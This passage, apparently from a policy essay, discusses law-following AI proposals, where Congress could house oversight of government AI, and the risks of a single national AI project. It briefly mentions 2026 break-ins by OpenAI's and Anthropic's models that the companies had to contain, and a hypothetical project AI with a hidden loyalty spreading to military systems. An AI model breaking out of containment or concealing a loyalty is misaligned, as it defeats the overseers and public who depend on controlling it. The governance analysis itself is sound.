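Someone has to teach the model how to interpret the law, probably a developer at first. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) records several criticisms from a meeting of more than forty scholars in Cambridge, England. One is that designers would have to choose whether a model follows a law's literal text or its purpose. Another is that automatic compliance might give rarely enforced rules effects that legislators never intended.

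The proposal would impose legal duties on software without making it a full legal person, which *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) identifies as the proposal's central innovation. Some participants feared that this would draw attention away from the companies, since a company might blame its model for breaking the law. Congress could prevent this by holding the developer or the agency liable as well.

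Supporters reply that developers already decide what their models refuse, often by ethical standards they wrote themselves. They argue that law is a better standard because elected legislators make it, it is usually clearer than ethics, and courts can correct a mistaken reading. This argument works well for established rules, such as the ban on taking bribes, but is much weaker in a constitutional crisis, when officials and judges may disagree about who holds power.

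O'Keefe and colleagues quote an AI forecast suggesting that a model could stay out of such a crisis and leave it to human forces. But if most military systems stood aside, a plotter who controlled the rest might win. Davidson and colleagues recommend testing models in advance on a huge range of disputed and even absurd cases. This would reveal some dangerous behavior, but it wouldn't settle how a model should act where the law has no agreed answer.

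Even a model that followed the law perfectly would carry out harmful but legal orders. O'Keefe concedes this in his 2026 article, and it is one reason he wants Congress to approve individual systems.

A developer could build a law-following model today, but it might lose the Pentagon as a customer. Under the D.C. Circuit's ruling against Anthropic, training a model to refuse tasks may be grounds for exclusion. A statute requiring law-following models would remove that risk, but the president could veto it.

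### Where to put an oversight body

Congress could give the job of overseeing government AI to several kinds of institution.

| Home | What it could lawfully do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Executive agency | Test models, write binding rules and punish violations | The president can fire its leaders |
| Arm of Congress | Audit systems, test models and publish findings | It cannot order an agency to stop |
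| Court-supervised panel | Approve or reject specific uses and enforce its orders | It needs a case or an application |
| Board modeled on the Federal Reserve | The same as an executive agency | Courts would probably let the president fire its members |

An executive agency would have the most expertise and the easiest access to other departments' systems. It could catch unreliable models and careless officials under any president who wanted it to. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned general procedural rules for agencies, so Congress could require the agency to publish its reasons or report to committees by a deadline. But those rules would not protect a director who found the president's own program illegal.

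Making the Justice Department independent would run into the same problem. Senator Sam Ervin's subcommittee considered this in 1974, after Watergate, and his plan relied on protecting the attorney general from dismissal. According to the Cato Institute's *On Dismantling Executive Branch Coercive Power*, Attorney General William Saxbe testified that real independence "could not be done without a constitutional amendment". His argument is much stronger after *Slaughter*.

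The Government Accountability Office (GAO) is better protected from the president because it is part of Congress, but that also limits what it can do. In 1986 the Supreme Court held that Congress could not let the comptroller general, who heads the GAO, order spending cuts, because Congress may not control officials who carry out the law. The GAO could test a model and report that it targets the president's critics, but it could not shut the model down. It can sue for some records that agencies withhold, but not for records of activities the president designates as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence.

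Congress could strengthen this option quickly, because each chamber can hire technical staff for its committees without the president's signature. The full research office O'Keefe wants would need steady funding, which usually comes from a spending bill that the president must sign.

Unlike the GAO, a panel of judges could order an agency to stop. Congress could model the panel on the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, whose members are sitting federal judges whom the chief justice assigns and the president cannot fire. It could require a judge's approval before an agency used AI to search Americans' records, and let the panel hire experts to inspect the logs. But the judges could not run a general inspection service, because the Constitution limits courts mainly to deciding cases. They would also hear mostly from the government unless the law provided for an opposing lawyer.

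Having the panel appoint an independent investigator would be legally riskier. The Supreme Court upheld a court-appointed prosecutor in *Morrison v. Olson*, but *Slaughter* did not settle how much protection from removal Congress may still give such lower-ranking officials.

The Court let the Federal Reserve's governors keep their protection from removal because of the history of national banks, and AI has no similar history. The president could therefore replace the members of an AI board modeled on the Fed. Congress could still give those members long terms and fund the board outside the annual budget. The Court upheld that kind of funding for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2024, and it could keep the board working during a budget fight.

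The most promising design would divide oversight between Congress and the courts. GAO auditors could examine logs and models, and judges could act on the auditors' findings. A law would have to give both groups access to classified systems and let someone outside the executive branch bring violations to court. A hostile administration could not fire the auditors or judges, but it could still withhold evidence from them.

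### Central control for safety

Some safety proposals would give the federal government much more control over AI, up to merging the leading developers' work into one national project. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that merging has advantages. Companies would have less reason to race one another, and a single project could spend more on safety and better protect its models from foreign theft. The 2026 break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models strengthen the case, because each company had to discover and contain its own failures, whereas one authority could impose the same precautions on all developers.

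But concentrating AI development in one project could also give a president the best AI in the country. Outsiders would struggle to audit the project because they would know far less than its developers, and no rival model would be good enough to monitor it. If the project's AI had a hidden loyalty, that loyalty could spread to every military system. When the Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, the company's customers could switch to another developer. With only one developer, a similar order might have left Congress and the courts with no advanced AI.

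AI may already favor the executive. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter argue that data centers and models are easier to control than the skills of millions of workers. Even a modest safety measure can add to that advantage. If chips ran only certified agents, for example, a president who controlled the certifier could deny AI to opponents.

Keeping development dispersed is also risky, because more companies would hold dangerous models and the least careful one might cause a disaster. Davidson and colleagues would centralize development in a single project only if other dangers made it necessary. In that case, they would prefer a partnership with private companies to nationalization, and would let several organizations sell access to the project's models. They also want legislators, courts and ideally allied countries to oversee the project, and no single official to control its main decisions.

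The government could get some of the safety benefits without owning the models. It could set common security standards, require companies to report accidents, and order a temporary pause after a serious one, with a judge reviewing any longer restriction. These measures would do less than a single project to stop companies from racing. If one stolen model could cause mass deaths, stricter central control might be worth the political risk. Congress would do better to set limits on that control before an emergency, while it can still refuse to create the project without them.
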